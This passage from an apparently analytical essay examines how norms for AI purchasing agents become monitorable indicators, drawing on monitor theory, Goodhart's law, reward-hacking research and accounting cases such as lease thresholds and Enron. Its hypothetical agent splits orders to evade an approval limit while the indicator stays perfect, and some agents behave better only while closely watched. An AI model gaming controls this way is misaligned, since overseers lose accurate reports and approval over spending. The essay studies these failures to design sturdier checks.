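| Alles and colleagues | A division of the audit programme into procedures that software can and cannot perform | The audit department and the pilot team, starting from a programme the company had approved |

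The formal checks on the care robot's rules are the only part of these methods that can find a loss of meaning automatically, and they depend on what people have thought to list. They exposed the problem of the unconscious user because the robot's stated purpose included summoning help for such a person. They would miss a confused user who refuses help after a blow to the head unless someone had listed that case as a concern. Calinescu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient, and they call for formal criteria for deciding this.

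At Siemens, the loss was visible for whole procedures, because those that were too hard to convert stayed on the auditors' list. Losses within a converted procedure are much harder to see. An auditor reading a file of approvals may notice that all of them came from someone who was on holiday that week, but a query that checks only for missing approvals will report that the file is complete. Koch's tuple has a similar gap, which a company could fill by adding an eighth field to each record for the parts of the norm that the control does not cover. For the EUR 5,000 rule, the entry might read "does not show that the approver understood the order".

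The methods also differ in who decides. Calinescu and colleagues involve the widest group, but they have no settled procedure for disagreements and call for better ways to negotiate which value should take priority. They would also like agents to adapt to new norms while in use, which could move some of these decisions from the group to the software. Koch's named owner makes it clear who is responsible, but the owner may not have written the condition. If a programmer decides that a monthly subscription counts as twelve small purchases, the head of procurement is accountable for a limit that no longer applies to most of the company's software spending. Calinescu and colleagues observe that engineers tend to overlook subtleties in norms and that other participants sometimes ask for technically impossible things. The head of procurement can correct the programmer's decision only if someone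 has written the condition in words they both understand.

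## Why an indicator can fail when behaviour changes

Even if everyone understands the EUR 5,000 condition, the company may not be able to tell when the agent breaks it. Software cannot observe some breaches in time, or at all. Others are easy to observe until the agent starts to act differently. Computer scientists have worked out the limits of observation in some detail. The theory about changing behaviour comes mostly from economics and machine learning.

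### What a runtime check can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises the rules that a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it just before a breach. Such a rule must meet three conditions. The monitor must be able to judge each run without comparing it with other runs. A later step must not be able to undo a breach, because the program could stop before that step. Every breach must show up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens".

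In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops any attempt to send once it is in the second state. The rule that no order above EUR 5,000 may leave the system without prior approval is also a safety property. Its monitor only has to record the approvals that have arrived.

A monitor can never declare a breach of the rule "every supplier who complains eventually receives an answer", because an answer could still come tomorrow, however long the supplier has waited. The rule is therefore not a safety property. A 30-day deadline would let the monitor detect a breach but not enforce the rule, because stopping the agent on day 30 does not produce an answer. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, since a monitor can stop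 a program but cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) later added this to the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

The condition about partial runs can force a monitor to block acceptable orders. Suppose a company accepts urgent orders if approval follows the same afternoon. A monitor that must prevent every breach has to block such an order, even if the approval would have come. Schneider observes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the intended one, but that the stricter rule may also forbid acceptable conduct. In the extreme case it forbids everything, so it prevents unauthorised orders by preventing all orders.

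### Norms that no single trace can show

A monitor cannot judge from one run whether an agent follows the norm of treating suppliers equally. Suppose the agent rejects a small firm's bid because the documents arrived a day late. The trace looks correct. To detect unequal treatment, the monitor would have to compare it with the trace of a run in which a large firm's documents were a day late.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of requirements like this. An ordinary trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by its full set of traces. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs. A delay of ten seconds in one run may be acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so nobody can judge that run alone. Another is a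 confidentiality rule that the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what other users observe. To check one trace, an analyst must compare it with a second trace without those commands.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that a system can break a hyperproperty by doing less than before. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the old version could have done, but it reveals the secret every time.

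Similarly, a purchasing agent that used to choose at random among three equally good suppliers might, after an update, always choose the best-known one. The old version could have placed any of these orders, so any check on single orders that passed the old version would also pass the new one. The company could discover the change only by comparing many orders. Koch assigned supplier ranking to periodic audits partly because "fair" is vague, but an audit would be necessary even if everyone agreed on a definition.

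### Incomplete records

A monitor also needs the relevant events in its records. *Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), defines a partial monitor as one that may be unable to distinguish two traces. If only one of the traces breaks the norm, no analysis of the record can show which one occurred. The designer can collect more information or, if that takes too many resources, weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every breach of it.

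In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) show how to weaken a norm systematically. In their main example, the speed limit is 60 miles per hour, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It catches every car at 80 but gives the same reading for a legal 60 and an illegal 70. The monitor in their model returns "undefined" for both, so it never confirms that a car has obeyed the limit. A company whose reports allow only "pass" and "fail" would have to choose one for these cars, and recording a pass would hide the fact that the camera cannot tell whether they were speeding.

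Alechina and colleagues' method replaces the ideal norm with one that uses only observable facts, chosen so that no other replacement would miss fewer breaches. For this camera, the enforceable limit is in effect 70. They want agents that reason about norms to know which norms are really in force, so that the agents can decide rationally whether to comply. But a driver who knows about the camera can drive at 70 without risk of a fine.

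*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) used a simulation to measure the effect of missing observations. Robots moved between offices through corridors, some of which had cameras, and a norm forbade them to enter an occupied office. A conventional monitor detected 11% of the violations when 20% of the corridors had cameras, and 55% when 60% did.

Criado and Such then tested a monitor that reconstructs moves it has not observed. If a robot starts in office E and a camera later records it leaving office A, the robot must have entered A in the meantime, perhaps while another robot was there. With 60% camera coverage, this monitor identified 71% of the violations. It detected another 10% but could not specify the forbidden move. Similarly, a company that receives goods for which it has no order can infer that somebody ordered them outside the system.

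But the simulated robots chose their moves at random. The same camera coverage would be much less useful for a robot that preferred corridors without cameras. *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014) studies agents that do respond to monitoring. In its small grid world, an agent that parks illegally gains 0.5 if undetected and loses 1 if detected. If *D* is the probability of detection, the average gain is 0.5(1 − *D*) − *D*. Ignoring the small loss from moving around the grid, illegal parking therefore has a positive average gain when *D* is below one third.

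The agents in this world act on the detection rate they assume. An agent that assumes too low a rate can learn from unexpected penalties, but one that assumes too high a rate keeps complying and has no reason to reconsider. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that an organisation could save money by monitoring new agents closely and relaxing the monitoring later. The saving would last only while the agent's estimate stayed too high, so a good result from a closely monitored trial is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if it continues to learn afterwards.

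### Missed violations and false alarms

An indicator that sorts purchases into breaches and acceptable conduct is a classifier, and three quantities determine how to interpret its results. Let *p* be the share of purchases that are breaches, *s* the share of breaches that the indicator flags, and *f* the share of acceptable purchases that it flags by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged purchase is a breach is

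*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The probability that an unflagged purchase is a breach is

(1 − *s*)*p* / ((1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)).

The values of *p*, *s* and *f* all depend on what the agent does, so *s* and *f* are not fixed features of the indicator. If the agent breaks the norm less often, *p* falls. If it breaks the norm in a way that the query does not cover, *s* falls. If its acceptable purchases start to look more like breaches, *f* rises. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 purchases.

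| | At first | The agent breaches less often | The agent breaches less visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of breaches flagged (*s*) | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Share of acceptable purchases flagged (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total flags | 108 | About 29 | 28 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% | 36% |
| Share of unflagged purchases that are breaches | 1.1% | 0.1% | 9.3% |

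In both of the later cases, the number of flags falls by almost three-quarters. The company might conclude that its agent has improved, but the number would be nearly the same if the agent's breaches had become harder to detect. Investigating the flags would hardly help, since about a third of them are correct in either case. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to examine purchases that the indicator passed, using evidence other than the fields it already checks. A random sample of 59 of these purchases would contain at least one breach about 6% of the time if the agent had improved, and more than 99% of the time if its breaches had become harder to detect.

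### How splitting orders defeats the approval rule

Suppose an agent makes 400 purchases, each with a single order. Forty of the orders are above EUR 5,000, and a manager approves all 40. The company's indicator, the share of orders above EUR 5,000 that have an approval, is therefore 100%. After an instruction to cut delays, the agent makes the same 400 purchases but splits 30 of the 40 large ones into three orders each. All 90 of these orders are below EUR 5,000, and nobody approves them.

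The agent now places 460 orders, of which only ten exceed EUR 5,000. All ten have an approval, so the indicator remains at 100%. But only 10 of the 40 large purchases (25%) now have an approval, down from all 40, and the other 30 are violations that the indicator misses.

Every record is accurate and the query works as written, but it still tests each order separately. While each purchase had exactly one order, measuring by order and measuring by purchase gave the same result, so no comparison on the old data could have revealed the difference. The percentage also doesn't show that the number of orders above the limit has fallen from 40 to ten. A company that tracked this number, or the total number of orders, would have had a reason to investigate.

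The company can still fix the rule within Schneider's limits, because a monitor can keep a record of earlier orders. The company could add up all unapproved orders to each vendor over 30 days and require approval once the total passes EUR 5,000. If the agent splits a EUR 9,000 purchase into three orders of EUR 3,000, the first goes through. The second would bring the total to EUR 6,000, so the check holds it for approval.

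If every split purchase stays with one vendor and within 30 days, the new rule flags all 30 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 20 groups of ordinary repeat orders, such as weekly coffee deliveries. Then only 30 of the 50 new flags (60%) are correct, and this percentage also depends on the agent's behaviour.

| What the agent does with the 30 purchases | New flags | Correct flags | Large purchases neither approved nor flagged |
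|---|---|---|---|
| Orders each one whole, with approval | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits each one, using one vendor within 30 days | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Splits each one so that no vendor's 30-day total passes the limit | 20 | 0 | 30 |

An agent that has stopped splitting purchases and one that has learned to spread them more widely produce the same 20 false alarms. A longer period, or a rule that groups related vendors, would catch more of the spread-out purchases but also combine more unrelated orders. The company has to weigh the time people spend on false alarms against the harm from unapproved purchases.

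### Goodhart's law and related theories

The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, in work on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control, in a passage quoted by *Embedded Agency* (2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Today it is usually worded as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the purchasing example, the regularity was that one purchase meant one order, and it collapsed when the size of an order began to determine how long the agent had to wait.

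In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, criticised the common practice of forecasting the effects of a new government policy by assuming that relationships estimated from past data would still hold. Lucas argued that these relationships reflected decisions people had made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently once the policy changed. To predict the effect of a new rule, an economist therefore has to model how people make decisions. Similarly, a year of data from an agent with no reason to split orders is little help in predicting what it will do once it has one.

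Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose two tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the employer pays a bonus of *b*₁ for an hour's progress on one and *b*₂ for an hour's progress on the other. The worker will divide the time between them only if *b*₁ equals *b*₂. If the employer cannot measure the second task, *b*₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. The employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, or to give the two tasks to different people.

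A software agent often has a limited number of steps, so a step used to check a vendor's background can't be used to complete another order. If its developer rewards completed orders and approval rates, the agent will probably check fewer backgrounds. Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage works because people will do some work without a bonus. An agent that learns only from rewards may not, so their suggestion to separate the tasks seems easier to apply to agents.

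David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises these mechanisms, and the examples in the table apply them to purchasing.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the best scores are partly luck | The vendor with a perfect record over six deliveries turns out to be only slightly better than average |
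| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme values | Approval within a day is a sign of good organisation, but approval within three seconds means nobody read the request |
| Causal | The measure accompanies the goal without causing it | Carefully considered orders tend to have long justifications, so the company requires 200 words, and the agent writes 200 words for every order |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different aim exploits the measure | The agent splits orders to avoid waiting for approval |

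According to *Embedded Agency*, the regressional variant seems the easiest to deal with, since statistical methods can allow for luck. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply, with little warning, outside the tested range. Better statistics would not help with causal failures either, but the company could vary the required justification length and check whether the purchases improve. In adversarial cases, the other party can respond to each repair, as firms have done by restructuring transactions around accounting thresholds. An agent can do this without intending to deceive.

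*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes a general explanation, the "proxy compression hypothesis". Evaluators reduce a complicated objective to a simple score, so different kinds of behaviour receive the same score, and training pushes a model towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. The approval indicator fits this description because it gives the same result for an ordinary EUR 3,000 order and for one third of a split EUR 9,000 purchase. This remains a hypothesis about large models, but it suggests testing an indicator by looking for bad conduct that scores as well as good conduct and is easier to carry out.

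Optimising a measure too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and that the strong form is more likely if very large gaps are rare but not negligible. For instance, if the largest purchase that can escape approval costs EUR 15,000, the damage from each one is limited. But an average over ordinary purchases is a poor guide to the danger if the agent can also sign a contract worth millions through the same loophole.

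*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for some ways of selecting a model's outputs by a proxy score, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. It may rise up to a threshold and then fall. The proxy score keeps rising on both sides of that threshold, so finding it requires an independent measure of the goal.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

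*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a proxy can be immune to gaming in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. A "policy" is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Let *J*₁(π) be the total true reward expected from policy π, and *J*₂(π) the total proxy reward expected from it. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that *J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) but *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′). Switching from π′ to π then raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

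Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

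The second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with a probability of one half and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has the higher expected proxy reward (0.5 compared with 0) but the lower true value (0.5 compared with 1).

This is an instance of their main theorem. If the available policies include every way of assigning probabilities to actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can reach every state. It also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, with later rewards possibly counting for less.

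The result depends on rewards being added up. Each policy has an expected frequency for taking each action in each state, and its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in which the frequencies should move. Unless two reward functions have effectively the same direction, some change in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities by tiny amounts can always make a small change of this kind, but an agent limited to a short list of policies may not have two that differ in this way.

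For this reason, Skalse and colleagues also found that any finite set of policies has at least one unhackable pair of reward functions that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails if the lists of frequencies for all the policies lie on a single line, because each reward function can then only rank the policies in one order or its reverse, or treat them all as equal.

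The theorem does not directly cover the share of large orders with an approval, because that share is a ratio of two totals, not a sum of rewards. It could apply if the developer trained the agent with a fixed penalty for each unapproved order above EUR 5,000. An agent that split every large purchase would then receive no penalty, while an agent that never split a purchase but missed one approval in a hundred would receive a small penalty. The first agent would therefore rank higher, although the second follows the norm far better.

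A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never lead from one to the other. The theorem still applies even among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and suggest that future work look for proxies that are approximately safe, safe with high probability, or safe under limited optimisation.

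*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking in a way that is closer to what a company would want to know. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. For a purchasing agent, the base policy could be its behaviour during testing, when 100% of large purchases had approval. It would be a clear case of hacking if a later version kept the indicator perfect while only 25% of large purchases had approval. The mere possibility of such a drop would not count as hacking.

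*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Such a model may rank two policies in the opposite order from reality, and this is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large range of policies. Even limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that the model will rank them correctly. However, limiting how far ahead the agent plans can keep the errors within a chosen bound. This matters for companies that test purchasing agents in a simulated market, because an agent may do well there by relying on something the simulation gets wrong.

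### Whether every change requires a new mapping

Wallach and colleagues want the validity of a measure re-examined whenever its context changes. This does not mean that every change in an agent's behaviour requires a new mapping. In the purchasing example, if the agent makes twice as many purchases of the same kinds in the same way, *p*, *s* and *f* stay the same and the company only needs more reviewers. If the agent breaks the norm less often, a smaller share of the flags will be right, but the indicator still measures the same thing. The company should then revise how it interprets a flag, but it can keep the mapping.

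If an agent starts splitting orders, the company needs a new mapping, because the query has to count purchases instead of orders. If the company gives the agent a payment card, the mapping for orders may still be correct, but some purchases no longer go through the order system, so the company has to extend the control to the card. A mapping can also fail when the agent has not changed, for example when a vendor starts selling by monthly subscription.

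The company may not know which of these things has happened, because different changes can produce the same readings. This is a good reason to test the indicator after a significant change, by sampling purchases that passed and trying to get an unapproved purchase through. If the indicator does well in both tests, the company can reasonably keep it.

### When an indicator survives

An indicator that counts approvals is much more likely to keep working when the agent changes if the agent cannot avoid the approval step. One requirement in Schneider's analysis is that every route to the action must pass through that step, a property called complete mediation in computer security. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule against sending works only if its designer has found them all. Similarly, a purchasing agent might be able to use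 a card, a supplier's website, an existing contract or another agent. The company has to make the approval step cover each of these routes or close the ones it doesn't cover.

The agent must also be unable to alter the check or the records the check uses, a requirement Schneider calls isolation. If the agent can enter a false order amount, the check can fail even when the program that compares the amount with EUR 5,000 is protected. The check must also receive the order before the company is committed to it, and be able to stop the order.

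These requirements would not have prevented the split orders, since all 90 went through the check. The step must also be one that the agent cannot divide. An agent can avoid a limit on each order by splitting a purchase, but it cannot avoid a limit on the total this way, because three orders of EUR 3,000 still add up to EUR 9,000. The total must include every vendor and must not reset on a date the agent can wait for. But a limit on all unapproved spending would also catch many of the 360 small purchases, a drawback of stricter rules that Schneider described.

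The company could instead require approval for orders of any size. The agent would then gain nothing by splitting purchases, and the share of orders with an approval would keep its meaning. Each approval would have to name the item, vendor and price, so that the agent could not use it for something else, and the approver would need a source of information other than the agent's description. The manager would also have 400 orders to approve instead of 40. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work instead of two, and a manager without that much time may start approving orders unread. The indicator would still accurately show whether somebody had approved each order, but it would be much weaker evidence that anybody had considered the purchase.

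## What firms did when accounting principles became known thresholds

The EUR 5,000 limit is invented, but accounting standard-setters have published similar limits for decades. Companies knew the numbers in advance and could write their contracts around them. Listed companies file accounts every year, so researchers can compare what they did before and after a limit took effect. But accounts are much less detailed than an agent's trace. They contain yearly totals and some notes, so researchers have to infer a manager's reasons from patterns in the totals.

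### The 75% and 90% tests for leases

Many companies rent aircraft, shops or machinery for years. A long lease can be much like a purchase on credit, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards, wanted companies to report such leases as purchases. *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting*, a 2004 press article, describes the principle in FASB's 1976 standard, SFAS 13, that a company should account for a lease as ownership if the lease transfers substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership. Accountants called such a contract a capital lease, and the company recorded both the asset and a debt on its balance sheet. Other long-term leases were operating leases, which appeared in the accounts only as rent and in a footnote.

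Because "substantially all" is imprecise, SFAS 13 supplied four tests, and a lease that met any one of them was a capital lease. Two were whether ownership passed to the lessee (the company renting the asset) and whether the lessee could buy the asset at a bargain price. The other two, known as bright-line tests, were whether the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's estimated life and whether the present value of the payments (what they are worth today, after allowing for interest) was at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

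The thresholds were exact, but companies compared them with quantities that were partly their own estimates. Suppose a truck costs $100,000 and should last eight years. A six-year lease covers exactly 75% of its life and is a capital lease, but a lease that ends one day earlier may not be. If the company estimates the truck's life at eight and a half years, the full six-year lease covers only about 71% of it and falls below the threshold. The 90% test depends on an estimated interest rate. If a five-year lease requires $22,000 at the end of each year, the payments have a present value of about $90,200 at 7% and about $87,800 at 8%. The company would report a debt at the first rate and none at the second.

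### How lessees responded to SFAS 13

*Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards* (Imhoff and Thomas, 1988) examines what US companies did when SFAS 13, the lease accounting standard, took effect. Most lessees already disclosed their capital leases in footnotes, so SFAS 13 mainly moved the information to the balance sheet, and an attentive investor would have learned little from it. But loan agreements often limited a company's recorded debt, and managers' pay could depend on returns calculated from the same accounts. Imhoff and Thomas expected recorded debt to double at companies with many such leases.

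There is some direct evidence that this worried companies. FASB at first gave them until 1981 to bring old leases onto the balance sheet, because lessees complained that an earlier deadline would put them in breach of existing agreements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, cut this period to two years.

Imhoff and Thomas first used the lessees in Compustat, a database of company accounts, with 1,987 observations of two-year changes between 1974 and 1980. They used the periods before and after the transition to estimate how capital leases would normally have changed. Then they related the unexpected change to *x*, the capital leases a company had kept in footnotes, as a share of its long-term capital. The unexpected change, as a share of the company's other assets, was

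0.021 − 0.55*x*.

For a company with *x* = 25%, capital leases were 11.65 percentage points lower than expected. If the two denominators are roughly equal, only about 45 cents of each additional dollar of footnoted leases reached the balance sheet. The positive constant probably reflects SFAS 13's wider definition of a capital lease, which brought in some contracts previously counted as operating leases.

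Airlines and retailers held a large share of these leases, so any other event that affected those industries between 1976 and 1978 could have produced the same pattern. To reduce this risk, Imhoff and Thomas paired 79 companies with many footnoted leases with 79 that had few, matching them by industry, size and total debt. The table shows the median changes during the transition, as a percentage of the companies' other assets.

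| Measure | Many footnoted leases | Few footnoted leases |
|---|---|---|
| Capital leases (present value) | −6.8% | −0.9% |
| Operating leases (payments due within five years) | +4.6% | +1.1% |
| All leases (payments due within five years) | −1.6% | −0.1% |

For the first group, the fall of 6.8% equals 45% of its earlier capital leases. The first two rows can't be added together because one is a present value and the other a sum of payments. When Imhoff and Thomas measured both kinds of lease by payments, the increase in operating leases equaled about 69% of the fall in capital leases at the median company. Much of the response was therefore a switch from capital to operating leases, which Imhoff and Thomas take as a sign that companies rewrote many contracts to qualify as operating leases.

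Some companies also appear to have changed their other financing. Of the 79 companies with many leases, 21 had unusually large increases in equity and 11 had unusually large decreases. For ordinary debt, 24 had unusually large decreases and 15 had unusually large increases. Both patterns would make a company look less indebted. But when Imhoff and Thomas compared the transition with the periods before and after it, neither pattern differed significantly from that of the matched companies at the 5% level.

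The evidence that SFAS 13 caused the shift between leases is fairly strong but not conclusive. The response grew with the amount a company stood to add to its balance sheet, and it remained after matching. But Imhoff and Thomas had no data on the loan agreements, and they ask why such similar companies had leased so differently in the first place. They also cite an argument that a standard may pass just when companies have stopped caring about it. For example, if a change in tax law had made capital leases less attractive, companies would have given them up anyway and had less reason to oppose the new rule.

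The totals also don't show how often the shift defeated the principle, because a lease adds the same amount to them whether or not the company kept most of the risk. A company that shortens a lease from six years to five returns the truck a year earlier, so the owner bears more of the risk that nobody wants it. The transaction has really changed, and calling it an operating lease may be correct. If the company also guarantees the truck's value at the end of the lease, it may have kept most of the risk, in which case calling it an operating lease is a violation that the threshold misses.

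### From structured leases to IFRS 16 and ASC 842

FASB spent years amending the tests, and by 1988 Imhoff and Thomas had counted thirteen further pronouncements on leases. In a press release on a staff report, the SEC (2005) described leases that clustered just short of the "bright lines". It blamed an "all or nothing" approach under which a company recorded either a liability for the lease or none, so companies accounted very differently for arrangements with similar economic outcomes.

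Mondaq's *Off Balance Sheet Arrangements Report and Recommendations of the SEC* gives the staff's estimate that US companies may have owed about $1.25 trillion in future payments under operating leases they couldn't cancel. This total is undiscounted and includes every ordinary office lease that was never near a threshold, so it doesn't measure how much companies hid by design.

ELFA, the US leasing industry's trade association, disputed the claim that companies generally engineer leases to stay off the balance sheet. Its survey found that "structured" operating leases made up only 1% of new business in 2004, and it credited new FASB rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with reducing them. But ELFA was counting synthetic leases, a specialised product, so the 1% would not include a plain equipment lease with a term set at 74% of the asset's life. The survey therefore only partly addressed the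 claim, and the industry had an interest in a low number.

Whatever the motives, leaving operating leases off the balance sheet changed how companies' finances looked. The IFRS Foundation, whose board sets accounting standards for much of the world outside the United States, cites a study of the effect in a review of academic research. Adding the leases to the balance sheet significantly affected six of nine common financial ratios, including return on assets and three measures of debt.

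In 2016 the international board replaced the old approach with IFRS 16, and FASB replaced it with ASC 842. Large listed companies began applying the new standards around 2019. Under both, a lessee records an asset and a liability for almost every lease longer than twelve months. IFRS 16 abolishes the distinction between operating and finance leases for lessees, while ASC 842 keeps it to determine how the expense appears in the income statement. FASB's guidance still includes the old 75% and 90% thresholds as one reasonable way to draw that distinction, but much less depends on them now that both kinds of lease go on the balance sheet.

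Companies can still record smaller lease liabilities by choosing a term of twelve months or less, or by agreeing to rent that varies with sales, which mostly stays out of the liability. *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?* (Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin) tests whether companies in the United States still have an incentive to use operating leases. Under SFAS 13, companies whose borrowing costs were more sensitive to their debt had a greater incentive to finance investments this way. The incentive is weaker under the new standard but still exists.

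This is what one would expect if lenders still treat the two kinds of lease differently, and it suggests that the revision worked in part. Changes in lease terms since 2019 are hard to interpret, however, because the pandemic began about a year after the new standards took effect and hit airlines and shops especially hard. An airline that signed shorter leases in 2020 may have been avoiding a liability, or it may not have known whether it would need the aircraft.

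### The 3% test and Enron

Accounting rules also determine whose assets and debts a company has to include in its accounts. In principle, a company should include those of any business it controls, so that it can't hide debts in a separate legal entity. This principle was difficult to apply to special-purpose entities, which companies set up for one narrow task, such as holding a power plant and borrowing against it. Such an entity may have no real management to control. US practice therefore settled on an indicator. A company could leave the entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money genuinely at risk.

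A 3% outside investment gives very little protection against losses. Suppose an entity holds assets of $100 million, financed by $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million of loans that the company has guaranteed. If the assets lose $20 million in value, the investor loses $3 million and the company has to cover the other $17 million. The entity meets the 3% test, and the company's balance sheet shows none of the entity's debt.

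The energy company Enron used such entities heavily. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), moving assets and liabilities off its books let Enron inflate its profit and its credit rating. Andrew Fastow, its chief financial officer, added the idea of dealing with entities that were supposedly independent but were run by Enron's own executives. In October 2001 the company disclosed a $1.2 billion drop in shareholders' equity, its credit rating fell, and by December it was bankrupt.

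A committee of Enron's board investigated, and its report (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually known as the Powers report, concluded that many of the most significant transactions seemed designed to improve the accounts rather than to transfer risk. The report also examined Chewco, a partnership managed by an Enron employee. Chewco failed even the 3% test because a cash reserve protected part of the supposed outside equity, which was therefore not at risk. Enron later had to add Chewco to its accounts for earlier years.

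Enron's case combines two failures, although it is often told as a story about exploiting a loophole. The first was a weak indicator, which an entity with exactly 3% outside equity and a full guarantee from Enron would have satisfied while defeating its purpose. The second was that Chewco broke the rule, and people failed to notice or to act for about four years. A stricter threshold might have helped with the first failure but not the second. Powers later told the Los Angeles Times that Enron's collapse was "a cultural issue as much as an accounting issue".

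In 2003 FASB replaced the 3% test for many of these entities with Interpretation No. 46, which bases the decision on who bears the risk. In outline, a company that would absorb most of an entity's expected losses has to include the entity in its accounts, regardless of how much the outside investor has paid in. Suppose the $100 million entity has a 10% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is $2 million, of which the investor bears $0.3 million and the company $1.7 million, or 85%, so the company would have to include the entity.

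This rule is much closer to the principle, but it depends on a forecast instead of a figure in a contract. If the company's analysts predict that the bad outcome would be a loss of only $5 million, the investor would bear $3 million of it. The company's share of the expected loss would then be 40%, and the entity could stay off its books. "Most" is also a threshold, at 50%. An auditor who doubts the result has to dispute the forecast, which is harder than checking whether a bank transfer arrived. In 2005, the SEC's staff still recommended that FASB continue its work on these rules.

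### The shortage of small losses

Investors, lenders, suppliers and employees use zero earnings as a threshold for judging companies because it is simple, though FASB never set it. A company with a small profit may get better terms from them than one with a small loss. The underlying norm is that accounts should show how a company has performed, and whether it made a profit or a loss is a very rough indicator of that.

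Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs that managers adjust earnings to avoid reporting a loss or a decrease. If nobody did, the number of companies at each level of earnings should rise and fall smoothly. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits, and the same break between small decreases in earnings and small increases. A common test for such a break compares the number of companies in one narrow interval with the average number in the intervals on either side.

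Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in papers published in 2005 and 2009 that the researchers' methods had produced the break. Earlier studies had divided earnings by the value of the company's shares to compare large and small companies on one chart. But companies that make losses tend to have lower share prices. A loss of one cent on a $1 share is 1% of the price, while a profit of one cent on a $5 share is only 0.2%. Dividing by price therefore tends to place losses further from zero than profits of the same size. The studies also left out companies without a recorded share price, which would distort the chart if those companies were more likely to report small losses. When Durtschi and Easton charted earnings in plain dollars, the break at zero disappeared.

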